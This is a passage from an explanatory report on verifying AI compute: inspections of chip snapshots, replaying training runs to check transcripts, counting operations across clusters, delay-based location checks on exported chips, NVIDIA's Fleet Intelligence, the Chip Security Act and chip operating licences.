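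An owner with physical access might have tampered with the logging, so Shavit wants inspectors to examine a random sample of chips. The inspectors would check each chip's serial number, read its hashes, and look for signs of tampering. They could visit the data centre or have the chips sent to a neutral site, with any storage removed first.

The required number of inspections depends on these quantities:

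| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *H* | Operations that make a training run "large" | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |
| *a* | Operations per chip per day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ |
| *C* | Chips the operator owns | 100,000 |
| *T* | Length of the forbidden run | 365 days |
| *T*ₘ | Time between rounds of inspection | 30 days |
| *f* | Snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| *p* | Desired chance of detection | 0.9 |
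| *s* | Chips inspected in each round | To be found |

A run of *H* operations over *T* days needs at least *H*/(*aT*) chips, so a randomly chosen chip took part with probability *H*/(*aTC*). The chip must also have saved a snapshot. With random timing, the chance that it saved at least one in *T*ₘ days is 1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ). The chance that one inspection finds evidence is therefore

*q* = (*H*/(*aTC*)) × (1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ)).

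All *s* inspections in a round fail with probability (1 − *q*)^*s*. There are *T*/*T*ₘ rounds during the run, and the Verifier wants the chance that they all fail to be at most 1 − *p*:

(1 − *q*)^(*sT*/*T*ₘ) ≤ 1 − *p*

Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − *q*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*s* ≥ [log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − (*H*/(*aTC*))(1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ)))] × *T*ₘ/*T*.

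(The appendix to Shavit's paper prints ≤ here, apparently by mistake.)

In the example, the run needs 314 chips, or 0.314% of the fleet. About 95% of those chips save a snapshot in any 30 days, so *q* is 0.298%. The formula gives 63.4 inspections every 30 days, or about 771 a year. Shavit expects one inspector to handle at least 1,000 chips a year, so one person could do all the inspections.

The caption to Shavit's results gives *T* as 30 days, but the numbers match a run of 365 days. With *T* = 30 the answer would be almost the same, at 758. If an operator uses fewer chips for longer, each inspection is less likely to succeed, but the operator has to avoid detection in more rounds of inspection. Shavit calculates that stretching a run to 100 times its length lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time doesn't help the operator either, because the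 same number of snapshots ends up on more chips.

When *q* is small, a 90% chance of detection requires about 2.4 inspections a year for every run of size *H* that the fleet *could* complete in a year. A 99% chance requires twice as many. The fleet in the example could complete 319 such runs, so the Verifier needs 771 inspections a year for a 90% chance. Taking snapshots more often, at one a day, would reduce this only to 733, while taking one every hundred days would raise it to about 2,830.

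### Smaller runs on faster chips

The operator's limit of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations is much higher than the threshold in the example, so the Verifier needs only 60 inspections a year. However, a snapshot taken before a run reaches *H* doesn't incriminate the operator, because the operator could have stopped there. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2*H*. To be 90% sure of catching a run that reaches the limit, the Verifier has to set *H* at half the limit and make about 120 inspections a year. The operator would then also have to explain permitted runs between half the limit and the limit.

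Shavit expects the number of inspections to rise as the technology improves. Better algorithms need less computation to reach a given ability, so the Verifier would have to look for smaller runs. Chips also become faster, so an operator could hide a run of the same size on fewer of them. The table shows how many inspections a year the formula requires, with the other values unchanged. The faster chip in the table performs 3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, three times Shavit's figure for an H100.

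| Threshold *H* | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 faster chips | 1 million faster chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 764 | 2,292 | 22,925 |
| 10²⁶ | 76 | 229 | 2,292 |
| 10²⁷ | 7 | 22 | 229 |

To be confident of catching a run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 of the faster chips, the Verifier would set *H* at 5 × 10²⁵ and make 458 inspections a year. Even the largest number of inspections in the table would require only 23 inspectors.

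These figures could be too high because they assume that training uses a chip's full speed. At 40% of peak, a run occupies two and a half times as many chips, and the original 771 inspections fall to about 308. The figures could also be too low because they use speeds for 16-bit arithmetic, and operators can train with numbers that have fewer bits. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4-bit formats at least double a chip's speed compared with 8-bit ones. The Verifier should assume the speed of the fastest arithmetic the operator could train with.

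Several operators might also each lend a few chips to a joint run. An international Verifier could respond by treating them all as one operator. Shavit estimates that catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations among 10 million of the faster chips would take 232,000 inspections a year, or about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. This approach would also require a register of every chip's owner, since inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about.

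### Explaining a snapshot

The Verifier can learn very little from a shard of weights alone, so the operator must also provide a *training transcript*. This contains the code and settings (including the random seed), the training data in order, and regular checkpoints of the whole model. A shard has millions or billions of values, so it would probably be very hard for the operator to invent a different training run that produces exactly the same values.

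Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original. Shavit instead builds on *proof-of-learning*, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 as a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model. The Verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, W(*i*) and W(*i* + *k*), repeats the *k* steps between them, and compares its own result W′ with the operator's:

‖W(*i* + *k*) − W′(*i* + *k*)‖ < ε

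The tolerance ε allows for small differences between one run and the next.

AI governance needs a stronger version of proof-of-learning, which Shavit calls *proof-of-training-transcript*. Someone who falsely claims to have trained another developer's model doesn't know how it was trained, but an operator hiding a forbidden run has the true transcript and can alter it. The operator may also be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original training. A good protocol would therefore be cheap to check and extremely expensive to fool. Nobody had one in 2023, and researchers had already found ways to fool proof-of-learning.

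Three rules would make forgery more difficult:

- *Start from a known seed.* Otherwise, the operator could split one long run into several short ones, or claim that the snapshot was just a set of random starting weights.
- *Commit in advance.* The chip logs a hash of the settings and data before training begins. The operator can't yet know which weights the chip will record, so it can't design a false transcript to match them.
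- *Keep some tests secret.* The operator has to submit its transcript without knowing how the Verifier will check it.

Committing in advance is harder with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training data. But if the Verifier can reproduce the model's outputs exactly, it can regenerate that data from the starting weights and the seed. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that developers have already made some reinforcement-learning training fully reproducible. This would not work for data from live users or other sources the Verifier can't replay.

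### Repeating a run exactly

Two runs with the same code and data usually diverge because computers round numbers. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds to 100 both times. But if it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits each long sum among thousands of units, and the order in which it combines their results can vary. The Verifier has to set the tolerance ε high enough to accept differences caused by rounding, which could also let some forgeries pass.

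Many developers now avoid this problem by fixing the order. *DASH* (2026) describes such *deterministic* training as increasingly standard in industry, though it can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek made the training system for its V4 model deterministic end to end.

Determinism is not quite enough, because an inspector would repeat part of the run on a much smaller cluster and perhaps on a different type of chip. Both changes can alter the order of the sums, and chips from different manufacturers also round differently. Two projects from autumn 2026 address these problems. The table compares them with the deterministic mode of Megatron Core, a widely used training library, using figures collected by Rhyner and colleagues.

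| System | What can change between the run and the replay | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | Nothing | 2% more time |
| CertiSum | The number and arrangement of chips, and AMD or NVIDIA | 11.8–60.5% more time |
| OPEN-1B | The number of chips, down to a single consumer device, and the type of hardware: NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips or ordinary CPUs | 5.2–6.8 times the time of 16-bit training |

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (*OPEN-1B*, 2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and released its data, code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Their software adds numbers in the same order on all the hardware it supports, so anyone can repeat a step and compare the results bit by bit. They ask volunteers to check different steps until together they have covered the whole run, which a company could not do if it kept its model secret.

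CertiSum is faster because it doesn't require a fixed order of addition. In 4-bit training, the chip's normal arithmetic is often precise enough to add the products without rounding, in which case the order makes no difference. CertiSum checks for this and exactly recomputes any results that fail the check. In a 200-step test on a model with 8 billion parameters, it produced identical training states on AMD and NVIDIA chips.

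CertiSum's overhead is at least 11.8% compared with ordinary 4-bit training, well above the 5% that Petrie and Aarne guess developers would consider a significant burden under a regulation. But CertiSum was up to 1.24 times as fast as 16-bit training, so a developer that now uses 16 bits might lose no speed by switching. The largest model in its speed tests had only 14 billion parameters, so its overhead on frontier models is unknown.

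Ansari rated proof-of-learning as "requires R&D" in April 2026, before either project appeared. Exact replay removes one of the method's main weaknesses, the need for an error tolerance ε, but the Verifier still has to choose which steps to repeat.

### Choosing what to replay

Suppose the operator's transcript describes 100,000 training steps with a checkpoint every 100 steps, which divides the run into 1,000 segments. If the Verifier replays ten of them, it repeats 1% of the run. If the run used the full 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, the replay would take a cluster of 1,000 H100s about 37 days at 40% of their peak speed. The operator would have to store all the checkpoints in the meantime, which would take at least 2 petabytes for a model with a trillion 16-bit weights.

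Checking ten random segments may not be enough. An operator could hide a long period of training in one false segment, which the Verifier would have only a 1% chance of choosing. But the weights would change much more in that segment than in the others, so the original proof-of-learning prioritizes checking the segments with the largest changes. To avoid standing out, the operator would have to spread the hidden training over many false segments. If half of the segments were false, ten random checks would have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one.

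Small changes to the training data are much harder to find. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a developer needs only a few examples to add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. If ten of the 1,000 segments are false and look normal, ten random checks have a less than 10% chance of finding any of them. Partial replay is therefore better suited to a rule about total computation than to a ban on particular data.

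*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested whether unusual measurements could help an auditor choose which training steps to check. The system audits a company that fine-tunes a model for a customer. The company commits to all its records before the auditor draws a random sample of steps, so it can't alter the records of the chosen steps. The auditor takes extra samples from steps with unusual changes in the weights or in the *loss*, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.

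This cut the median time for an audit by 49% in one setting and 67% in another, compared with purely random sampling, when the cheating involved changes to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. It made one audit for skipped updates 38% slower, since these rarely looked unusual. A Verifier should therefore keep some of its sample purely random, especially since the operator supplies the measurements and could smooth them.

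Xia and colleagues also explain why a checkpoint must include more than the weights. The optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, keeps running averages from earlier steps. The checkpoint must include these averages, the state of the random number generator, and the position in both the training schedule and the data. Without them, an honest replay could produce different weights.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that reduces the overhead of recording each training step. It multiplies the weights by a fixed set of random directions and hashes the much smaller result to produce a fingerprint. An operator can't change just a few weights without changing the fingerprint. Occasional replays check that the steps between fingerprints followed the declared method. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19% and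 memory use by at most 11%. However, the fast version depends on a disguised program that the operator must not be able to copy or alter. For AI governance, running this program in a secure module would be more convincing than running it on the operator's own computer.

Some alternatives avoid replay. *PoLO* (2025) embeds a chain of watermarks in successive checkpoints and checks the watermarks instead, so attacks that exploit replay no longer apply. This may help to prove who owns a model, but the Verifier can't learn from a watermark what data or how much computation the training used. The Verifier could also test whether a checkpoint has partly memorised recent training data. Liu and Sharma warn that such a test can confirm that the model was trained on the declared data but can't rule out training on undeclared data too.

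### Recording more than the weights

Snapshots show what a chip was doing at a few random moments. The *guarantee processor* in the flexHEG design would watch the accelerator all the time. Petrie and Aarne list five possible sources of data:

| Source | What the processor could learn |
|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | The model's architecture and weights |
| Instructions from the host | Which calculations the chip performs |
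| Network traffic | Which chips are working together |
| Performance counters | Operations, memory use and traffic |
| Power use | The type of workload, and whether other records are plausible |

To lie, an operator would have to keep all these sources consistent. For existing chips, Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the guarantee processor on the network card, which handles the data passing between servers and can also read the accelerator's memory. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting similar records with separate devices on the network cables.

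Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that an accelerator runs ten *kernels* (small programs that the host sends it) a second, and that 1 KB is enough to describe each one. Recording every kernel would therefore take 10 KB of storage a second.

| Record | One chip, per year | 100,000 chips, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot hashes | 1.2 KB | 117 MB |
| Full snapshots of 20 GB | 730 GB | 73 PB |
| Kernel descriptions | 315 GB | 31.5 PB |

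The hashes would fit in almost any secure module. A year of kernel descriptions from one chip would fit on an ordinary solid-state drive, but combining descriptions from many chips is difficult. If 100,000 chips worked on one model, they would produce 1 GB of descriptions a second. A million chips would produce 10 GB a second, which Petrie and Aarne say is more than an ordinary drive can write.

A sensible minimum for each snapshot would be a 32-byte hash, the time, the location of the weights in memory, and a hash of the running program. At 200 bytes per snapshot, this would take up only 7.3 KB a year. The operator could keep more detailed records itself, with their hashes in the secure log.

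An operator might not have to hand over detailed logs immediately. Petrie and Aarne suggest treating them like an aircraft's black box, which investigators open only after an incident, or releasing them after a delay, when they contain fewer commercial secrets. Inspectors could also re-examine old logs with better software in a few years, so an operator that fools today's software would still risk being caught.

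### Counting operations across a cluster

A limit on the computation behind a model requires a count that follows the data from chip to chip, but a single running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back to A. B reports a total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 operations.

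Petrie and Aarne solve this by keeping a separate count for each chip:

1. The operator switches every accelerator off and on again to clear its memory. Each guarantee processor starts a new session with a count of zero.
2. Each guarantee processor counts the operations on its own accelerator.
3. When an accelerator sends data to another, its guarantee processor attaches its whole list of counts.
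4. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own list. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher count.

| Event | A's list | B's list |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

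The total is now 3,000 on both chips. Each entry needs about 28 bytes, 16 to identify the session and 12 for the count. A list for a million chips would take up about 30 MB, and one for the operator's 100,000 chips 2.8 MB, both small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange. At the end, the guarantee processors could certify that the total was below the limit without revealing the exact number.

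The count includes every operation that could have affected the result. It can miss work that the operator threw away, such as failed attempts to generate training examples. It also depends on an accurate count for each chip, but the chip's performance counters, the obvious source, are unavailable in NVIDIA's confidential mode.

An operator could still save a model just below the limit, restart the cluster and reload the weights as "data". Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that the guarantee processor hash everything that enters the cluster. Large amounts of data would need either a statement from an auditor who had inspected the data or proof that it had existed for some time, such as three months. With a three-month delay, an operator would need more than two years to join ten runs of 10²⁶ operations. But honest developers also resume old models and use fresh data, so the auditors would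 have a lot of work.

### Hidden weights and exempt chips

Different programs store weights in different parts of memory, so the firmware has to find them. Shavit suggests that the chip log the locations the operator declares, along with a copy of the compiled program, so that an inspector can check the locations against the program. A stricter option is to run only programs that have been checked and signed by a server the Verifier trusts. Petrie and Aarne's version takes a snapshot of the whole memory, so the firmware doesn't have to find the weights, but the operator has to explain everything in the snapshot. Baker and colleagues note that deliberately disguised programs remain a problem with this approach too.

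Operators also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, which has no weights to record. Shavit suggests that the chips could save snapshots of memory and code during every type of job, and inspectors could decide afterwards which ones came from AI training. This would burden even small projects. A shard from a small model can look just like one from a large model, so the operator would need a transcript for every training run that an inspected chip recorded.

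Until someone finds a reliable way to recognise large training runs, Shavit would exempt some chips from monitoring. The guarantee would then cover only the remaining chips, and even a small exemption could leave enough chips for a large run. If the operator exempted 5% of its 100,000 H100s, those 5,000 chips could reach the limit of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations in about ten months at peak speed. Restricting the connections between exempt chips would make them much less useful for a large run, but inspectors would need a way to confirm that the restrictions stayed in place.

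### Checking a transcript without reading it

A training transcript contains almost everything a developer wants to keep secret. ReplayAudit doesn't protect these secrets, because its auditor sees the model and the data. Shavit proposes a *trusted cluster*, a small group of chips that the operator and the Verifier both trust, with no outside connection or permanent storage. The operator first gives the Verifier only the hashes of its transcript, and the Verifier chooses which segments to test. The operator then loads the real files into the cluster, which checks them against the hashes, replays the segments and reports only whether they pass. The cluster can also test whether the model and data comply with the rules.

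Shavit expected that each type of AI chip might need its own trusted cluster, because a replay on different hardware might not match the original. Methods like CertiSum could let one cluster check work from several manufacturers' chips. At $30,000 per H100, the 1,000 chips in the earlier example would cost $30 million, though paying for the clusters could be easier than agreeing on who builds and guards them.

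A *zero-knowledge proof* would avoid the need for a trusted cluster. It shows cryptographically that a calculation is correct without revealing anything about the secret inputs. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 system that takes just under a second to prove one training update for a model with 10 million parameters. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, each update of a trillion-parameter model could take up to 28 hours to prove, and a run of 100,000 updates could take about 300 years.

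## How is attestation being used to locate and license exported chips?

Replaying training runs is still mostly a research project. Governments are starting with an easier use of attestation, which is to check whether an exported chip is still in the country its buyer named. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them there. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 in 2024 and 2025.

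Smuggling usually begins with a legal purchase. A researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says a shell company or distributor imports the chips into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has too few resources to follow every sale.

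### How delay limits distance

Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compared ways of locating chips in 2024. In IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, they found *delay-based location* the most promising. It relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A *landmark server* at a known place sends the chip a fresh nonce and starts a timer.
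2. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the timer and checks which chip the signature came from.

If the round trip takes a time *t* and the signal travels at speed *v*, the chip's distance *d* from the server satisfies

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2.

Light covers about 200,000 km a second in ordinary optical fibre. A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km of the server.

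| Round trip | Maximum distance in fibre | Maximum distance at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

A cautious Verifier would use the larger distances in the last column, because a smuggler might build a faster link. Radio signals, for example, travel through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum.

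Suppose a buyer promises to keep its chips in Johor Bahru, a Malaysian city across the strait from Singapore, and the landmark server is in Singapore. The nearest part of mainland China or Hainan is almost 2,000 km from the server. A round trip over that distance would take about 20 ms through fibre and at least 13 ms even at the speed of light in a vacuum. If the chip answers within 10 ms, it can't be in either place.

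The operator can make a chip seem farther away by holding back its reply, but not nearer, because the chip can't sign a nonce that it hasn't received. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one proves very little. Replies can also be slow because cables rarely follow a straight line, routers delay messages, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing takes 5 ms, a chip seems up to 500 km farther away than it is. The server can repeat the test and keep the shortest time, which removes most of the delay from busy networks but none of the signing time. It could subtract the signing time only if it knew the shortest time in which the chip can sign.

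Several landmarks can locate a chip more precisely than a single landmark can. If two servers are 1,000 km apart and the replies show that the chip is within 600 km of the first and 500 km of the second, it must be where the two circles overlap, an area 100 km wide and about 460 km long.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. This is usually enough to identify the country, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. It may not be enough near a border. Johor Bahru, in Malaysia, is about 25 km from central Singapore, so a chip that appears to be in one city could be in the other.

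GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, as Transformer notes, and an operator can easily fake them. GPS would be more precise in the open.

The timer locates the chip's private key, not necessarily the chip itself. A simple relay attack fails because forwarding the nonce from a computer in Johor Bahru to a chip in China adds a detectable delay. But if the operator extracts the key and copies it to the computer in Johor Bahru, that computer can answer in time while the chip works in China. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each GPU by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. The method recognised up to 100% of GPUs in small tests, but those tests don't show how well it would tell millions of chips apart.

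### Cost and the alternatives

Brass and Aarne estimated that a location system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, because many of the chips already have the necessary keys. Transformer cites a higher estimate, also from IAPS, of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks alone, based on 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. If the system covered 4 million chips, even the highest figure would be about $3 per chip a year. A demonstration on H100s used servers rented from Google, so the landmarks may not need new machines.

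In September 2026 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the method with its alternatives. They considered site visits by inspectors, owners mailing chips to an inspector, video inspections, inventory software, and three kinds of geolocation: GPS, delay, and guessing a chip's location from the networks it connects to. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only site visits and delay-based location met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

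The researchers then compared the cost of the two methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Site visits did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based location in any of them. CSET nevertheless recommends combining delay-based location with a small number of visits. This makes sense because the methods have different weaknesses. An inspector can find a computer that is answering with a stolen key, but can't visit every data centre each day.

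Neither method tracks a chip while it is being shipped. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) points out that delay checks reveal little during shipping and storage, when a chip has no power and can't reply. This is a serious gap, since smugglers often divert chips in transit. The best evidence of diversion might then be that a chip never reports. To notice this, BIS would need a register of every exported chip and a deadline for each chip's first reply. Brass and Aarne also recommended a central register.

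### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA introduced its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. The company presents it mainly as a way for data centres to look after their GPUs. The owner installs a small program, an *agent*, on each host computer. The agent collects data on power use, temperature, utilisation, memory errors and network connections and sends it to NVIDIA's cloud service, which warns the owner about faults. The service is free, and NVIDIA has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects.

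The service also keeps an inventory. Once a day, or whenever the owner asks, it checks each GPU through NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service and shows the owner a pass or fail result on a dashboard.

Fleet Intelligence works on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but supports attestation only on the last two. Hopper GPUs, including the H100, can attest their firmware through other NVIDIA software, so the limit seems to come from the service rather than the hardware. This matters for enforcement because, without a signature from the GPU, an operator could presumably alter the agent and send NVIDIA a false inventory.

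NVIDIA has published less about how the software finds a chip's location. Before the release, an NVIDIA official said that the software would measure communication delays to NVIDIA's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The Decoder, a technology news site, cited a Reuters report that the accuracy would be similar to that of other internet-based location services. But NVIDIA doesn't explain the method in its description of the finished product. It says only that owners can group machines enrolled at the same site. A label chosen by the owner would be much weaker evidence than a measured delay, so BIS would need to know which one it was receiving.

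On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require *neoclouds* (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and NVIDIA would continue its own visits to customers' sites. NVIDIA said that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is probably a small share of the total, since it shipped about 4 million in 2023 alone.

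The requirement applies to some overseas cloud providers, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. NVIDIA did not give a start date or list the chips covered. The company has not announced a penalty for customers that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A smuggler could avoid the requirement by posing as a business other than a cloud provider.

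The agent can read data from a machine but can't change its settings. If an owner removes the agent, the GPU keeps working and NVIDIA stops receiving reports. The requirement will therefore help most with customers that want to keep buying from NVIDIA. A shell company that plans to disappear after one shipment has little reason to comply. Three days after the announcement, NVIDIA's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee that no company could stop smuggling alone and called for industry and government to work together (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

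### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and four House members from both parties introduced a matching bill six days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The bill covered advanced chips and computers that already need export licences. Exporters would have to fit them with a "chip security mechanism" and report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

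The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provisions. The mechanism it requires must, as far as practicable, allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among these options and have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the 2025 version.

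Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. An operator that knew the date could bring the missing chips back, or borrow others, before the inspectors arrived. The objection seems sound, though Commerce could fix this by requiring visits at short notice.

The same text limits Commerce to techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. This would favour firmware updates and inspections over new tamper-resistant hardware, which chipmakers would still have to develop. The requirement applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so it seems to leave out chips already abroad that stay with their current owners.

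By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Its supporters had attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had approved its inclusion the day before. Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent it needed. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it, and the White House could still ask for changes.

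According to Eastland, the final version would require a mechanism for either tracking a chip's location or monitoring inventory. The law's effect would depend heavily on which mechanisms Commerce accepted. If it accepted inventories that owners compile themselves, a smuggler could meet the requirement by submitting a false one. CSET's researchers judged inventory software insecure, and Feldgoise advised BIS to accept only methods that met all four of their criteria.

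### The arguments in Congress

Chipmakers have opposed the bill since 2025. That July, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents NVIDIA and other American chip companies, and other industry groups sent the House Foreign Affairs Committee a letter that called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a review of their technical feasibility before Congress legislated. In March 2026 the association described the requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

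Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, says, however, that NVIDIA told him chip tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview he gave to *MIT Technology Review*, in which he said that the company's representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. They never put it in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine. Later that month, NVIDIA announced that it would require a location tool for some of its own customers, which made Foster's account easier to believe.

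The two sides have also disagreed about timing. Critics of the original 180-day deadline said that major chip design changes take two to three years. Supporters replied that no redesign was needed. James Petrie, one of the researchers behind flexHEG, told Transformer that NVIDIA's processors already contained the key that location checks need, and IAPS estimated that a system could be ready in as little as six months. The one-year deadline now looks reasonable for a firmware update but not for new hardware.

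A system that works with honest customers might still fail against smugglers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank that supports such systems, concedes in *The Chip Security Act* that software and firmware are easier to deceive than purpose-built hardware, but answers that a large smuggling operation would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. This argument is good if smugglers have to take each chip apart to steal its key, but weak if a single software flaw can be exploited on every chip.

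Opponents also fear that tracking would drive customers away. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the bill with a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US restrictions. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

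The satellite example is the better evidence, because Huawei made its sales in a market where the United States already bans many of the best American chips. We can learn little from those sales about whether a buyer in Malaysia or Brazil would reject a chip because of location checks. Some governments may well be suspicious, as China's already is. But buyers would have to weigh that suspicion against the performance of the alternatives, and in 2025 Transformer judged that Huawei's chips were far behind American ones in quality and production volume.

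Some of the opposition is to things the bill did not propose. After Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips in 2025, NVIDIA said they contained no "kill switches" or backdoors and argued against adding any. Transformer points out that neither delay-based location nor the bill required kill switches or backdoors. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says companies would hold the location data and contact the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

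### Licences that run out

Some proposals would go further and stop chips from working for unauthorized users. In May 2025, Foster was planning a bill that would have directed regulators to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he later sponsored, included only the tracking. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* also mentions a proposal by lawmakers to disable chips remotely if an adversary uses them illegally.

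An export licence is a legal permit to ship a chip, whereas an *operating licence* is a signed file that the chip checks. Without a current one, the chip slows down or stops. In a January 2024 RAND report, Kulp and colleagues call their version *offline licensing*. The chip can check the signature without an internet connection, so an operator could bring the file into an isolated data centre on a memory stick.

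A simple licence might be

licence = Sign(issuer's key, chip identity || licence number || allowance),

where the allowance is the number of operations the chip may perform. The chip would handle it as follows:

1. It checks the signature and confirms that the licence contains its own identity.
2. It checks that the licence number is higher than the last one it accepted, which it keeps in a monotonic counter. The operator therefore can't use the same licence twice.
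3. It subtracts each operation from the allowance as it works.
4. When the allowance reaches zero, it runs slowly or not at all until it receives another licence.

A licence that allows a set number of operations is safer than one with an expiry date, because an operator could extend an expiring licence by setting the chip's clock back. But the chip must also stop the operator from resetting the count of remaining operations to an earlier value.

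The size of the allowance determines how much computation a smuggler could do before the chips stopped. The table assumes that 5,000 H100s disappear just after receiving new licences and then run at full speed. It compares their total computation with the 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations that the operator in the earlier example promised not to exceed.

| Allowance, at full speed | Operations by 5,000 diverted chips | Share of the limit | Licences issued per day for 100,000 chips |
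|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4.3 × 10²³ | 0.3% | 100,000 |
| 30 days | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 10% | 3,333 |
| 1 year | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 124% | 274 |

A computer can easily sign 100,000 licences a day, but with a one-day allowance, a failure at the issuer lasting more than a day would stop every honest operator's chips. A 30-day allowance seems a better compromise. Operators who renewed their licences with half the allowance left could keep working at full speed through a failure of about two weeks.

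A licence doesn't reveal where a chip is, but the issuer could refuse to renew the licence until the chip passed a location check. This would be a form of *geofencing*, in which a chip's location determines what it can do. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* distinguishes this from merely finding a chip.

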